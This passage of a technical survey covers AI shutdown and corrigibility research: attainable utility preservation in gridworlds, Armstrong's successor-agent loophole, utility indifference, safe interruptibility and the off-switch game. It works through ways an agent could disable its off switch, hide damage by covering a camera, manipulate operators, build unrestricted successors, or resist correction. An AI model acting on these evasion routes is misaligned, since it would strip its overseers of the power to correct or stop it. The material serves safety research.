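Starting state AUP compares what the agent can attain now with what it could attain when the episode began. It could attain 250 under R_on at the start, so shutdown counts as the largest possible change. The same would happen with a fixed baseline in Turner's "Bad Priors" example. The penalty therefore gives the agent another reason to disable the switch.

The starting-state baseline also causes the failure in Interference. In that level a pallet moves by itself, and the agent should reach its goal without stopping it. The pallet's movement takes the world away from its starting state, so the agent blocks it. Krakovna and colleagues have a version set in a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish, but a starting-state penalty gives it a reason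 to take the dish off the belt so that nobody eats it. According to the guide to the experiment code, in a larger version of this level the agent needs more than the default 4,000 episodes of training on the auxiliary goals before it interferes. An undertrained agent could therefore pass such a test even though its penalty rewards interference.

The inaction baseline assumes that the agent has taken only null actions since the start. In Correction, that agent would have been off from the end of the second step, so surviving counts as a large change and Inaction AUP leaves the switch alone. The baseline follows the null actions all the way to the shutdown, rather than assuming that the agent waits once and then does its best.

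Inaction AUP fails Offset because the agent puts the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, as in the earlier example. Relative reachability fails in the same way, although Krakovna and colleagues found that it passes if it ignores the number of steps needed to reach each state. Taking the vase off the belt then carries no penalty to offset, since the agent can still put it back.

The stepwise inaction baseline, which full AUP uses, avoids both failures. It gives the agent no reason to put the vase back, and it doesn't penalize the agent for the pallet's movement, because the pallet moves whether the agent acts or waits. With rollouts added, AUP passes all five levels.

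But offsetting isn't always bad. Naiff and Goel point out that a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it before leaving. Similarly, suppose an agent has disabled its off switch, perhaps by accident, and could repair it in time for a scheduled shutdown. Under the inaction baseline, the repair would lower the penalty because it would return the agent to the course of events that would have occurred had it done nothing. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent now expects to stay on if it waits, so repairing the switch would lower its attainable utility and incur a large penalty. The stepwise baseline best discourages the agent from disabling its switch and from putting the vase back on the belt, but it also discourages the agent from undoing its own mistake.

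### The weight on the penalty

The result also depends on λ. The agent's net reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ, as in any level where doing so ends the episode, so the agent never reaches the goal if λ is above 1.

This explains why Model-free AUP and Starting state AUP leave the switch alone if λ is greater than 1, as Turner and colleagues report. At that setting, reaching the goal has negative value, so neither agent would pursue it even if there were no switch, and neither has any reason to disable the switch.

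With rollouts, there can be a range of λ in which the agent finishes ordinary tasks but still accepts shutdown. Suppose the designers divide the penalty by what the agent could attain after a single null action, as in the 2019 formula. At the first step in Correction this is about as much as the agent gains by surviving, so the scaled penalty for disabling the switch is about 1. The agent then pays λ to disable the switch and earns 1 − λ at the goal, for a total of

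$$-\lambda+(1-\lambda)=1-2\lambda,$$

ignoring discounting and the small penalties for walking. At λ = 0.67 the total is −0.34, compared with 0 for waiting, so the agent leaves the switch alone. On these assumptions it would do so for any λ above about one half. (The designers couldn't divide by what the agent can attain after the full rollout, because under the zero rule that amount is zero.)

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. With rollouts, this procedure could stop just below 1, where the agent finishes its task and still leaves the switch alone. Model-free AUP has no such margin, because the highest λ at which that agent will finish any task is roughly also the highest at which it will disable the switch.

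The range depends on the size of the task reward. If the goal in Correction were worth 2, the same plan would score 2 − 0.67 − 0.67 = 0.66, and an agent with rollouts would disable the switch at the default setting. A designer who tested the penalty with a small reward therefore could not assume that it would work with a larger one.

### What so small a test can show

Krakovna and colleagues describe their gridworlds as simplistic but useful as a proof of concept, and the same is true of Correction. It gives clear evidence about design choices because one-step comparisons and decrease-only penalties fail there, even though the environment is tiny and the agent knows everything about it. There is no reason to expect them to do better in a harder environment.

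Passing Correction is weaker evidence, because an agent that never did anything would also pass. The level therefore can't be used to distinguish accepting shutdown from being unable to act. AUP also reaches the best outcome on the other four levels, which partly addresses this problem, but none of them combines a useful task with a switch that the agent could leave alone while doing it.

Correction also makes shutdown certain, which is the easiest case for AUP. The penalty for avoiding shutdown rises with the chance of shutdown. In the earlier example of a press one step away, a robot with λ = 0.67 left the switch alone only if that chance was above about one in three. The level doesn't test an agent that expects to run undisturbed for years and finds its off switch in the way. It also uses a timer instead of a person who decides when to press, so there is no one the agent could talk out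 of shutting it down.

The planners also had a perfect model, which included the switch's location, the effect of touching it and the time of the shutdown. An agent that didn't know about the deadline would predict that it would stay on if it waited. It would therefore predict no gain in attainable utility from disabling the switch, and the penalty would be close to zero. Such an agent might have no motive to look for the switch, but it would also have no reason to avoid removing it if it stood on the shortest path to the goal.

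Correction provides little evidence about how many random goals AUP needs. Turner and colleagues found that five were enough across their levels, and took this as a sign that abilities to pursue different goals are correlated. In Correction the zero rule guarantees this, because being off is the worst outcome for every auxiliary goal with rewards between 0 and 1, so shutdown would almost always count as a loss even with a single random goal. The level with the crate is a better test, and Turner saw the largest drop in performance there when he used fewer goals.

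Later work applied AUP to environments where full rollouts are harder to compute. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used it in large worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, and *Auxiliary Utility Preservation*, a code repository, adapts it to OpenAI's Procgen games. In the Game of Life experiments, the agent had to avoid disturbing existing patterns, and Turner stressed that it did so with "no model, no rollouts" and one random auxiliary goal. This greatly reduces the computation needed, but it also brings back the one-step comparison that led Model-free AUP to disable its off switch.

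## Objections to the claim that such agents accept shutdown

Most objections to the claim that AUP agents accept shutdown come from dropping one of three assumptions in the Correction level: there is a single agent, it knows exactly when the level will shut it down, and nothing happens afterwards.

### An agent that builds another agent

Stuart Armstrong, who had proposed the never-activated baseline with Levinstein, raised the problem of successors soon after Turner published AUP in 2018. He imagined an agent that releases a second agent, deliberately beyond its control, which pursues the first one's task and also keeps the first one's penalty as small as possible. The argument has three premises:

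1. The penalty counts only what the original agent could attain. In that calculation, the new agent is part of the environment.
2. The original can program the new agent to help or hinder it by just enough to keep its attainable utilities level.
3. Once the new agent is running, the original can take ∅ forever, and ∅ has no penalty.

If all three hold, the new agent can pursue the task without restraint. The original still accepts shutdown, as Theorem 3 predicts, but pressing its switch only stops a machine that was already idle. The new agent incurs no penalty for protecting itself unless doing so changes what the original can attain, so it has the same reason to resist shutdown as the coffee robot.

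Turner doubted the second premise. He argued that if the original couldn't take over the new agent, the new agent would get in the way of the original's other goals and lower their attainable utility. If the original could take it over, their attainable utility would rise. AUP penalises both changes. *Towards a New Impact Measure* makes the more general claim that creating a high-impact successor is about as impactful as being one, because the penalty doesn't depend on who is to blame. But the argument doesn't cover a new agent that helps and hinders the original in amounts that cancel out.

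Armstrong also made a formal argument against the 2018 version, in which goals score the agent's record of actions and observations. Suppose the new agent controls what the original agent observes, and makes those observations the same whether the original releases it or takes some pointless action. Swapping the names of these two actions in the definition of any auxiliary goal gives another goal of about the same length, and therefore about the same weight. Goals that distinguish the two actions thus come in pairs of about equal weight, so the total penalty for releasing the new agent is about the same as for the pointless action, even if the new agent goes on to transform the world.

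Turner answered this with an additional rule, which he called intent verification. Any action other than ∅ gets a penalty of 1.01 unless it makes the agent's task more attainable than doing nothing would. Setting up a device to fake the agent's observations doesn't advance the task, so the rule should exclude it. Armstrong replied that any restrained plan also contains steps that hold the task back, such as telling a machine to stop making paperclips, so the rule couldn't separate honest restraint from evasion. Turner thought that many restrained steps would still be better than doing nothing, but he left open how far this was true. He also accepted that in a fully predictable world where a task can wait, the rule would make the agent put off starting until the last possible moment.

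The rule also has trouble with successors, because building a capable helper usually does advance the task. The suspicious part is programming the helper to keep the original agent's attainable utilities constant, and the rule can single this out only if it's a separate action. Turner acknowledged that an agent with large, composite actions could get a plan past the test. For such agents, he suggested allowing only the null action ∅ and the best action for the task, or one close to it.

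Armstrong returned to the subject in 2020 with *Appendix*, which describes a robot that must press a button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the wall contain teleporters that would make the robot very powerful, and the auxiliary goal is to reach a place accessible only by teleporting. AUP works at first. The robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from a teleporter, so that its ability to reach one never changes. But if it can build a second robot from nearby materials, it can do so without penalty while standing two moves from a teleporter. The second robot then walks straight into the alcove. This is worthwhile if walking to the button would take three turns longer than building the second robot.

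*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, also by Armstrong, covers other versions of the penalty. With a one-step comparison, the new agent needs to stay still for only two turns before it is free. Null-action rollouts are harder to evade. The original does nothing both in reality and in the simulation, so the new agent can't tell the two apart and has to keep the original's attainable utilities level permanently. Armstrong thinks a clever agent could still manage this, much as he can keep little cash in his pocket but carry a bank card to get more. He concedes that a large set of auxiliary goals imposes many constraints at once, but points out that the new agent is useful even if it only reduces the penalty.

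The zero rule makes the second premise easier to satisfy when shutdown is close. Suppose that in Correction the agent could spend its first step starting a second robot instead of disabling the switch. The agent is off after a five-step rollout whether or not it starts the robot, so its attainable utility is 0 in both futures and the penalty is zero. The 2018 version would prevent this, because its canary rules out every action when shutdown is certain, but the 2019 version has no canary. In the gridworlds, all reward stops when the episode ends, so the agent gains nothing from a delivery made after its shutdown. The agent would have a reason to start the second robot if the designers scored the task by whether the delivery ever happened.

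Armstrong argues that the penalty depends on the agent's future options, so an agent can evade it by restricting those options in advance. For example, a robot that disables its own ability to turn while walking could pass a forbidden button without becoming more able to press it. This trick alone doesn't help an agent avoid shutdown, because the baseline under shutdown is zero, and a surviving agent could match it only if it could attain nothing on any auxiliary goal. The agent therefore needs a successor to evade the penalty for surviving.

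Turner replied to *Appendix* that this was probably "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". Later that month he proposed a revised penalty that uses the agent's own task as the only goal and penalizes only increases in the agent's ability to do it. He reasoned that an agent would have little use for a successor that made it no better able to achieve its task. In Correction, the revised agent disabled its switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, whereas Model-free AUP disabled it at any λ up to 1.

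Armstrong found a way around this too, using a problem that another commenter had noticed. The original agent can program the successor so that finishing it on time and pausing for one step lead to the same expected task reward. The penalty compares only those two options, so it stays at zero throughout the construction. Turner mostly agreed that the underlying problem was an agent's ability to restrict itself, but he didn't think it was fatal, since he had solved earlier problems by changing the design.

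Armstrong's examples are enough to refute a general guarantee. They say less about a factory robot that can't build or program anything, for which the second premise is simply false. (A later design by Aran Nayebi extends its shutdown guarantee to agents that create other agents.)

### What the agent expects if it does nothing

AUP preserves whatever the agent predicts will follow from the null action (∅), so it leads the agent to accept shutdown only if that prediction includes the shutdowns people want.

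One critic asked Turner what the status quo would be for an agent that "dies" unless it does something like getting food. Turner replied that he assumed ∅ would keep the agent online in a low-power state, and that an agent that needed more than this would do nothing, by Lemma 3. Lemma 3 doesn't quite apply, because this agent could feed itself, but Theorem 3 gives the same result if the budget is low enough. With such a budget, a warehouse robot that had to plug itself in every evening would let its battery run flat.

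Designers could fix this by making recharging part of ∅, which never has a penalty. But then anything else the standby routine does to keep the power on would also go unpenalized. If the robot's switch is broken and a person unplugs it instead, a standby routine that plugs it back in would undo the shutdown without penalty. The designers would have to specify in advance which interruptions are faults and which are people's decisions. Another critic raised the same problem with the Survival Incentive level. The switch there could be a supervisor's signal, which the agent should respect, or an obstacle, which it should remove, and the agent has no way to tell which from the level.

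A mistaken prediction is harmless in Turner's "Bad Priors" example because the agent has done nothing irreversible by the time it sees the person prepare the switch. The mistake would matter more if the switch blocked a shortcut, because an agent that wrongly thought the person was very unlikely to press the switch would remove it at almost no penalty. If the agent then learned of its mistake, AUP would give it no reason to put the switch back.

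However, if the agent makes one bad prediction, people can lose one means of shutting it down and still have the others. If the person goes to the circuit breaker instead and the agent predicts this, ∅ again leads to shutdown, and AUP penalises the agent for interfering. People lose every means of shutdown only if the agent keeps predicting wrongly and each switch happens to be in its way.

The agent can also affect the prediction through its own earlier actions, but doing this gradually does not reduce the total penalty. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a person will switch the agent off, and it dissuades them over fifty conversations, each lowering the chance by one percentage point. Each conversation has a penalty of 0.01V, where V is again what the agent could attain by staying on. The total is 0.5V, the same as for a single conversation that removed the whole risk.

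However, the order of the agent's actions can matter a great deal. Suppose a camera records a storeroom. If the recording shows any damage, there is a 91 per cent chance that the person will switch the agent off. Otherwise, the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent.

| Order of actions | First action | Second action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage the room, then erase the recording | 0.9V | 0.9V | 1.8V |
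| Cover the lens, then damage the room | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, the damage raises the chance of shutdown and erasing the evidence lowers it again, so the agent incurs the penalty twice. In the second case, covering the lens doesn't change the chance of shutdown if the agent then stands idle, because there is no damage to record. Once the lens is covered, causing the damage doesn't change it either. The table includes only the penalties that arise from shutdown and assumes that a covered lens doesn't worry anyone. Turner knew that an agent might conceal its effects to reduce people's reactions, and relied on intent verification to prevent this. A simpler precaution is for the person to commit to switching the agent off whenever the camera loses its view, so that covering the lens itself incurs a penalty.

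### Approval incentives

Turner's "approval incentives" rest on this kind of commitment, and lead an agent to avoid whatever would make people switch it off. The designers promise to leave the agent running until the epoch ends, the agent signals that its canary has triggered, or they see it behave badly. Turner speculated that designers might be able to extend this approach far enough to force agents with quite arbitrary goals to behave acceptably.

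As he admitted, the incentive fails for small harms that the agent is "practically sure" nobody will discover. The formulas from the corridor show how sure it would have to be. Suppose the harm would add 0.05 to the agent's task utility, V is 1 and N × ImpactUnit is 0.01. If the harm would be discovered with probability d, and discovery leads to shutdown, the scaled penalty is 100d, so the harm is worthwhile if d is below 0.0005, or one in 2,000. With a budget ten times as large, the threshold is one in 200. Both thresholds ignore the harm's other effects on attainable utility and the task utility the agent would lose by being off.

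Approval is also a misleading name, because AUP penalises changes in the chance of shutdown in both directions. Suppose people are disappointed with an agent and have a 50 per cent chance of turning it off. If it does its job well enough to reduce this to 10 per cent, the penalty is 0.4V, the same as for misbehaviour that raised it to 90 per cent. With the budget above, the scaled penalty is 40, so the agent can't win back their trust. Turner's promise mostly avoids this problem by keeping the initial chance close to zero, where there is little left to reduce, but this doesn't help an agent that people are seriously thinking of switching off.

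One critic doubted that an AUP agent could do anything useful if every action besides making the reference paperclip made people slightly more likely to turn it off. Turner replied that the more people approved of an action, the smaller this effect should be, but he did not know whether the result would be too restrictive. A small budget makes the agent accept shutdown, but shrinking the budget also makes this problem worse.

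### If someone will switch it back on

The zero rule treats every shutdown as final, and Turner left open what should change if the agent expects to be reactivated. Suppose that a shutdown removes only a share c of what the agent could attain on its auxiliary goals. Under the zero rule c is 1, but for an hour of maintenance it might be 0.1. The penalty for avoiding shutdown then becomes

$$\text{Penalty}(\text{avoid}) = p\,c\,V.$$

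A temporary shutdown usually gives the agent less reason to resist, which offsets the much weaker deterrent. If the agent would lose the same share c of its task utility, its gain from avoiding shutdown is pcU. Then p and c cancel out, so the agent interferes with the switch only if U exceeds V/(N × ImpactUnit), as before.

They don't cancel if the task is urgent. Suppose a robot has to deliver coffee to a meeting that starts in half an hour, and a technician is about to switch it off for an hour. The robot would lose the whole task, worth 1, but only a tenth of what it could attain on its auxiliary goals. With the corridor's budget, where V is 1 and N × ImpactUnit is 0.5, the scaled penalty for disabling the switch is 0.2, so the robot disables it. If it treated the shutdown as final, the scaled penalty would be 2, and it would let the technician proceed.

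The same thing happens when designers switch an agent off to correct its reward function, which is a large part of what an impact measure is supposed to make possible. According to *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the penalty gives the agent no reason to seek or avoid a change to its task, because the task does not affect how well the agent could pursue the auxiliary goals. If the agent expects to return in ten minutes with the same abilities and a different task, c is close to zero. But it may lose all further reward from its present task, which nobody will be pursuing. The agent then has a strong reason to avoid correction and almost no penalty for doing so. This assumes that the agent counts the corrected machine as itself. If it does not, c returns to 1 and the full penalty applies.

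Designers could avoid the problem by continuing to count the agent's attainable utility after shutdown as zero, even if the agent knows that it will be restarted. A robot that powered down for ten minutes to have a worn part replaced would then incur the same penalty as for destroying itself. An agent about to be shut down anyway would incur no long-term penalty for wiping its own disk first, because its attainable utility would be zero whether or not anyone could restart it. The rule is inconvenient for ordinary maintenance, but it seems worth keeping because it makes the agent less likely to resist correction.

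### What keeps running after shutdown

An agent may accept shutdown and still leave something dangerous behind. Turner therefore required an impact measure to be "shutdown-safe", meaning that it penalises plans that would have a high impact if someone disabled the agent partway through. His example of such a plan was juggling bombs, which has a low impact only while the juggler keeps going.

Null-action rollouts address part of this. Throwing a bomb into the air counts as a large impact even if the agent plans to catch it, because in the rollout the agent does nothing after the throw. In one of the 2018 gridworlds, the agent had to reach its goal without running over a dog, and it waited to enter the dog's path until near the end of its plan, when it could do so without a penalty for stopping there. Since standby looks much like shutdown from outside, an agent that can safely stop at any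 point should also be safe to switch off at any point.

AUP's simulated wait resembles shutdown only until the rollout ends. AUP then calculates attainable utility as if the agent starts acting again and acts as well as possible, which an agent that is off can't do. Suppose an agent lights a kiln that will burn down the workshop after 60 steps unless someone turns it off. After a five-step rollout the agent could still turn it off, so lighting it has almost no penalty. If a person then shuts the agent down at step 10 and nobody else knows about the kiln, the workshop burns. With a 100-step rollout, the penalty would reflect the fire. Turner's long-term penalty is safer in this respect because its rollout lasts until the end of the epoch, but he noted that an agent could also try to delay its impact until after that.

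Even a long rollout misses much of the danger if the agent expects to be off by the end of it. Suppose the fire would reduce what a working agent can attain by D, and the chance of shutdown is p. The fire affects what the agent can attain only if it stays on, so the penalty is (1 − p)D. With D = 0.4 and p = 0.95, the penalty is 0.02, a twentieth of what it would be for an agent that was sure to stay on, although the workshop burns in either case. The zero rule therefore weakens AUP's protection against lasting harm as shutdown becomes more likely, and at p = 1 only the canary and the immediate penalty remain.

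The critic who asked about food also proposed a plan that exploits this. If people are going to shut the agent down in 100 steps, the agent seizes control now and programs itself to shut down irreversibly when those 100 steps are up. It ends up off whether or not it seizes control, so the long-term penalty is zero. If it could also have seized control one step later, the immediate penalty may be small too. This agent shuts down on time, but people have no control over it until then.

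Turner answered that the canary would stop the agent if shutdown were certain, and that seizing control even one step early would matter a great deal compared with making a paperclip. He also argued that an agent pursuing the auxiliary goals would cancel the automatic shutdown, making its attainable utility much higher than if it had waited, and that intent verification should rule out the self-imposed shutdown. The cancellation argument fails if the shutdown is irreversible, as the critic had specified. The canary also requires complete certainty, so a remote chance of survival would disable it. Turner himself was reluctant to declare any setup safe against a very intelligent adversary.

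Designers can reasonably use ordinary engineering to handle a heater or conveyor belt left running, with a switch that cuts power to both the robot and the equipment. A successor of the kind Armstrong described also keeps running after its creator is off, but it could resist the engineers.

### Whose abilities the penalty protects

AUP measures what the agent can do, although people care about what they themselves can do. Turner decided against measuring people's attainable utility directly because it would be complicated to calculate, and because an agent that had to leave people's abilities unchanged could never help them. He used the agent's own attainable utility as a proxy, on the grounds that different goals require many of the same resources. For example, an agent that takes over a power station becomes more able to pursue almost any goal, while the town that depended on the station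 becomes less able to pursue its goals.

The two measures differ most obviously at shutdown, when the agent loses everything it could attain but the person who pressed the switch may lose very little. AUP avoids a problem here only because it doesn't penalise the press. It doesn't measure the benefit to the person, so it does penalise the agent for making shutdown easier. Suppose the intercom to the control room is broken, and repairing it would raise a worried operator's chance of getting the agent switched off from 50 to 90 per cent. The penalty for the repair is 0.4V, where V is what the agent would lose by being shut down. An AUP agent with a small penalty budget would therefore leave the intercom broken, which fails the broader standard of corrigibility that Soares and colleagues set.

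The agent can also harm people without changing its own abilities. If it locks a gate that it has the code for, it can attain as much as before, but workers without the code can't get to their tools. The approval incentive helps if the workers can have the agent switched off, but it doesn't help a passer-by who can't reach the switch or influence anyone who can.

Choosing better auxiliary goals would narrow the gap, but it would also put some human values back into the measure. Krakovna told AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. She credited the point to AI safety researcher Rohin Shah and mentioned Armstrong's example of a robot whose effect on a bucket of water matters only if people care about the bucket. Other critics worried that random goals would mostly concern things nobody cares about, such as the positions of air molecules,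 and that a robot without the right sensor would miss a poisonous gas. Shah expected that, in practice, a measure that ignored human values and still prevented every catastrophe would leave the agent unable to do much.

Turner later defended the narrower claim that an agent, unless its goal is actually malicious, has reason to do catastrophic harm only to become more able to achieve that goal. If so, the proxy has to detect gains in power but doesn't have to detect a locked gate. The narrower claim suits shutdown fairly well, since an agent that disables its switch gains power over the people who wanted to press it, and the zero rule makes that gain large. It doesn't help with Armstrong's objection, where the successor gains the power and the original agent's attainable utility stays the same.

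## Other ways to value being switched off

AUP leaves an agent with its usual reasons to stay on but penalizes it for acting on them, and most of the penalty comes from the zero rule. Other proposals change the value assigned to being off, or whose payoff that value measures. Some of them remove the motive to resist shutdown altogether, which a penalty can't do, but they have drawbacks that AUP doesn't.

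### Paying the agent for what it would lose

Under utility indifference, an agent that is shut down receives the utility it would have expected from carrying on. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with an AI that might turn against people and a guard who will blow it up at the first sign of defection. The AI has a reason to take control of the detonator first. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, taking the detonator would only add a step that could go wrong, so it would most likely leave it alone. The designers must be able to read and change the AI's utility function, but they don't have to understand its goals.

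Soares and colleagues put the idea into a model with three steps. The agent takes an action a₁, makes an observation o that shows whether anyone has pressed the shutdown button, and then takes a second action a₂. It has a normal utility function, U_N, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. The two combine as

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody pressed the button},\\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody pressed it}, \end{cases}$$

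$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed};\, a_1].$$

The first term of f adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from U_S.

Take the coffee robot with γ = 0.9, whose switch someone may press at the end of the present step with probability p. Bringing the cup was worth 1 + 9(1 − p), and cutting the wire was worth 9. Suppose the robot now receives 9 if it is shut down. Bringing the cup is then worth

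$$1 + 9(1-p) + 9p = 10$$

whatever p is, so the robot never cuts the wire. Soares and colleagues prove the general version: the agent won't give up any normal utility, however little, to make a press more or less likely. AUP would penalise the robot for cutting the wire, but under utility indifference it has no motive to cut it.

The compensation has to be exact. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent that runs a car factory and gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, the public presses a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2. At each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby for the press to come earlier or later. If electric cars are worth 1.5 after the press, the agent lobbies for a later press. If they are worth 2.5, it lobbies for an earlier one. It doesn't lobby if they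 are worth exactly 2. A designer who fixed that number in advance would have to guess it correctly, so Holtman has the agent compute the compensation when the button is pressed. The corrected agent never lobbied, even in runs where one lobbying action could have moved the press by five steps.

### How indifference fails

An agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the shutdown button has no reason to make sure the button works. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that leaving out the code that stops the machines when someone presses the button would gain the agent 0.01 of normal utility but lower the expected value of U_S by 1,000. Then f rises by 1,000.01 to keep the two cases equal, so the agent comes out 0.01 ahead and leaves out the code. This is a worse form of the successor problem that Armstrong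 raised against AUP. An agent under AUP needs a clever successor to get around the penalty, whereas an indifferent agent builds unstoppable machines whenever that is slightly more convenient.

The formula also rewards the agent for arranging its own shutdown after bad news. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected normal utility given no press is then 10, and f also gives the agent 10 when the button is pressed, so the agent builds the arm. By the same reasoning, an agent that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to doing damage after bad news so that people would press it.

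*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) identifies a third failure in a simpler version of the scheme, where the compensating reward equals what the agent would expect after reaching a state in which people can shut it down. If avoiding that state lowers the agent's expected reward at all, the agent goes there and lets people shut it down. If avoiding it brings even a trivial gain, perhaps because the parts of the shutdown button are useful for something else, the agent avoids it. Setting the compensating reward to what the agent would get by avoiding shutdown removes this incentive, but the agent is then exactly indifferent and nothing determines what it does. Carey considers letting the human break the tie. The agent would then defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, which would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy.

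A variant called causal indifference repairs the first two failures. Carey and Everitt write its objective as

$$\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{do(not pressed)}] + \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{do(pressed)}],$$

where "do" means that the agent's model sets the button by hand and draws no conclusions from it about anything else. In the coin example, setting the button to "not pressed" tells the agent nothing about the coin, so it expects 5 with or without the arm and has no reason to build it. On the building site, leaving out the stopping code lowers the second term by 1,000 and raises the first by only 0.01, so the agent writes the code.

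Causal indifference still gives the agent no reason to keep people well informed. Carey and Everitt describe a case where an operator would prefer shutdown half the time and the agent gets more reward by manipulating them. The agent obeys every request to shut down, but the manipulated operator sometimes fails to make one. The operator's average result is −1/4, whereas shutting down every time would have given 0.

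Holtman argues that the building-site failure comes partly from the model, in which nothing in the world can alter the agent's utility function. He puts the reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent or anyone else can change it, and shows that the agent then tends to protect its own shutdown behaviour. He claims that his design meets all five criteria of Soares and colleagues in a large set of non-hostile worlds. The protection is limited, though. When a visitor offered the agent extra petrol cars in return for deleting its correction term, it refused four cars and accepted six. The design is also sensitive to small gains, as Carey's example would suggest. The agent left the button alone when pressing or disabling it reduced that step's production by 1 per cent, but pressed or disabled it when doing so raised production by 1 per cent. To prevent this, Holtman proposes building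 the button so that interfering with it uses substantial resources.

In its original form, utility indifference costs little usefulness as long as nobody presses the button, because the agent behaves exactly like one that is sure nobody will. That is also its main weakness as a safety measure, since such an agent makes no preparations for being shut down. Soares and colleagues see a conflict here between two of their own criteria. An agent that spends time and effort keeping itself easy to shut down is no longer purely pursuing its normal goal, and they don't know how much it ought to spend. (A lexicographic design, which ranks the switch above the task, settles the question by giving the switch absolute priority.)

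### What an agent should want once someone presses the button

These schemes assume that the designers can write down U_S, the utility function the agent follows after the shutdown button is pressed. The agent has to carry out its own shutdown, so someone must specify what counts as doing it well. AUP avoids this problem because shutdown is something that happens to the agent.

A designer might try to make an agent do nothing by giving every outcome the same utility. Arbital points out that this leaves the agent's behaviour undefined, because every action is then equally good. The agent might carry on with what it was already doing, and its behaviour could be coherent and harmful. If the designer instead rewards the agent for being off for as long as possible, it might first build a second machine that keeps working after the agent shuts down, gathering all the matter it can and using it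 to make sure that nobody ever switches the agent back on.

Arbital adds a condition to exclude trivial answers such as a rock, which switches itself off and does nothing else. The same utility function must produce a harmless shutdown in a generally intelligent agent, one that would make paperclips if it were given that goal instead. The function must also stay safe however many options the agent has.

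As in the example of the moving car, even an agent that sincerely tried to stop would need more guidance on how to do so. Soares and colleagues imagine one partway through constructing a building when the button is pressed. If it drops control of the heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down what it has started, parts of it must keep running for hours or days. If it is told to dispose of anything dangerous first, it might do so in some unwelcome way.

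A good U_S would also need a safe way to take over from U_N. Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets three conditions for a switch between two utility functions: the AI wants to keep the switch and its effect even if it can modify itself, it doesn't want to prevent the button from being pressed, and it doesn't want to cause it to be pressed. Goldstein avoids switching between goals by making shutdown the agent's only final goal. Such an agent would have no motive to resist shutdown, and if it became able to escape human control, it would shut itself down instead, which would warn people about its abilities. It might still manipulate people into pressing its button, as Soares and colleagues warned, but Goldstein considers this problem less serious than they do.

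### Keeping interruptions out of what an agent learns

An agent that learns from experience can develop a bias against being switched off without reasoning about its off switch. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average (ignoring travel time), which is less than sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, even though the designers consider the boxes outside more important.

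One approach is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour rather than as a feature of the world. When a person presses the button, an interruption policy temporarily chooses the robot's actions. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite learning under such interruptions, it ends up behaving as well as it could if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Under this approach, the agent should never learn a value for being off.

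Whether this works depends on the learning rule. Q-learning, a standard method for learning Q-values by trial and error, moves its estimate for an action towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where r is the reward the agent has just received and s′ is the state it has reached. The second term assumes that the agent will take the best action next, even if an interruption is about to make it take another. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the Q-value of the action that the agent actually takes next, so the interruptions enter its estimates.

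Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the difference with two states and γ = 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 per step or move to the second state for a reward of 1. In the second state, it can earn 1 per step by staying, but an interruption gives it 0 and sends it back to the first. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If an interruption comes half the time in the second state, the value of moving falls to 1.6. An agent that has learned this value settles in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. With Q-learning, the learned value of moving remains 2.

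Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in any finite environment where the agent can reach every state from every other, provided it keeps trying every action in every state. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but a small change makes it so. During an interruption, the modified update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption imposed. They also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

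The theorem requires the button to fail sometimes during learning, because if every press took effect, the agent might never explore the places where people interrupt it. The probability that a press works must approach 1 gradually. One permitted schedule is 1 − 1/log t at step t, under which about 93 per cent of presses work after a million steps.

The result also doesn't cover an interruption that is part of the environment, as in Correction, where an agent that learns Q-values will correctly conclude that disabling the switch increases its reward. Safe interruptibility removes the learned motive to resist only if the agent's Q-values still include rewards that the interruption will prevent.

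That assumption makes the agent somewhat less useful. If people switch a robot off at two every night, it should put down whatever it is carrying at five to two, but it won't if it acts as though nobody will interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong think that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution. They also leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, without learning Q-values, can be made safe in the same way.

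### Zero as the human's payoff

In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, being off is again worth zero, but here that is its value to the human. The robot has no goal apart from the human's and is uncertain what the human wants. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off; or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. The human knows U, the action's value to them.

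Suppose the robot believes that U is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60. If it acts at once, the expected payoff is the midpoint, 10. If it waits, a rational human allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. The expected payoff is then

$$\int_0^{60} \frac{u}{100}\,du = 18.$$

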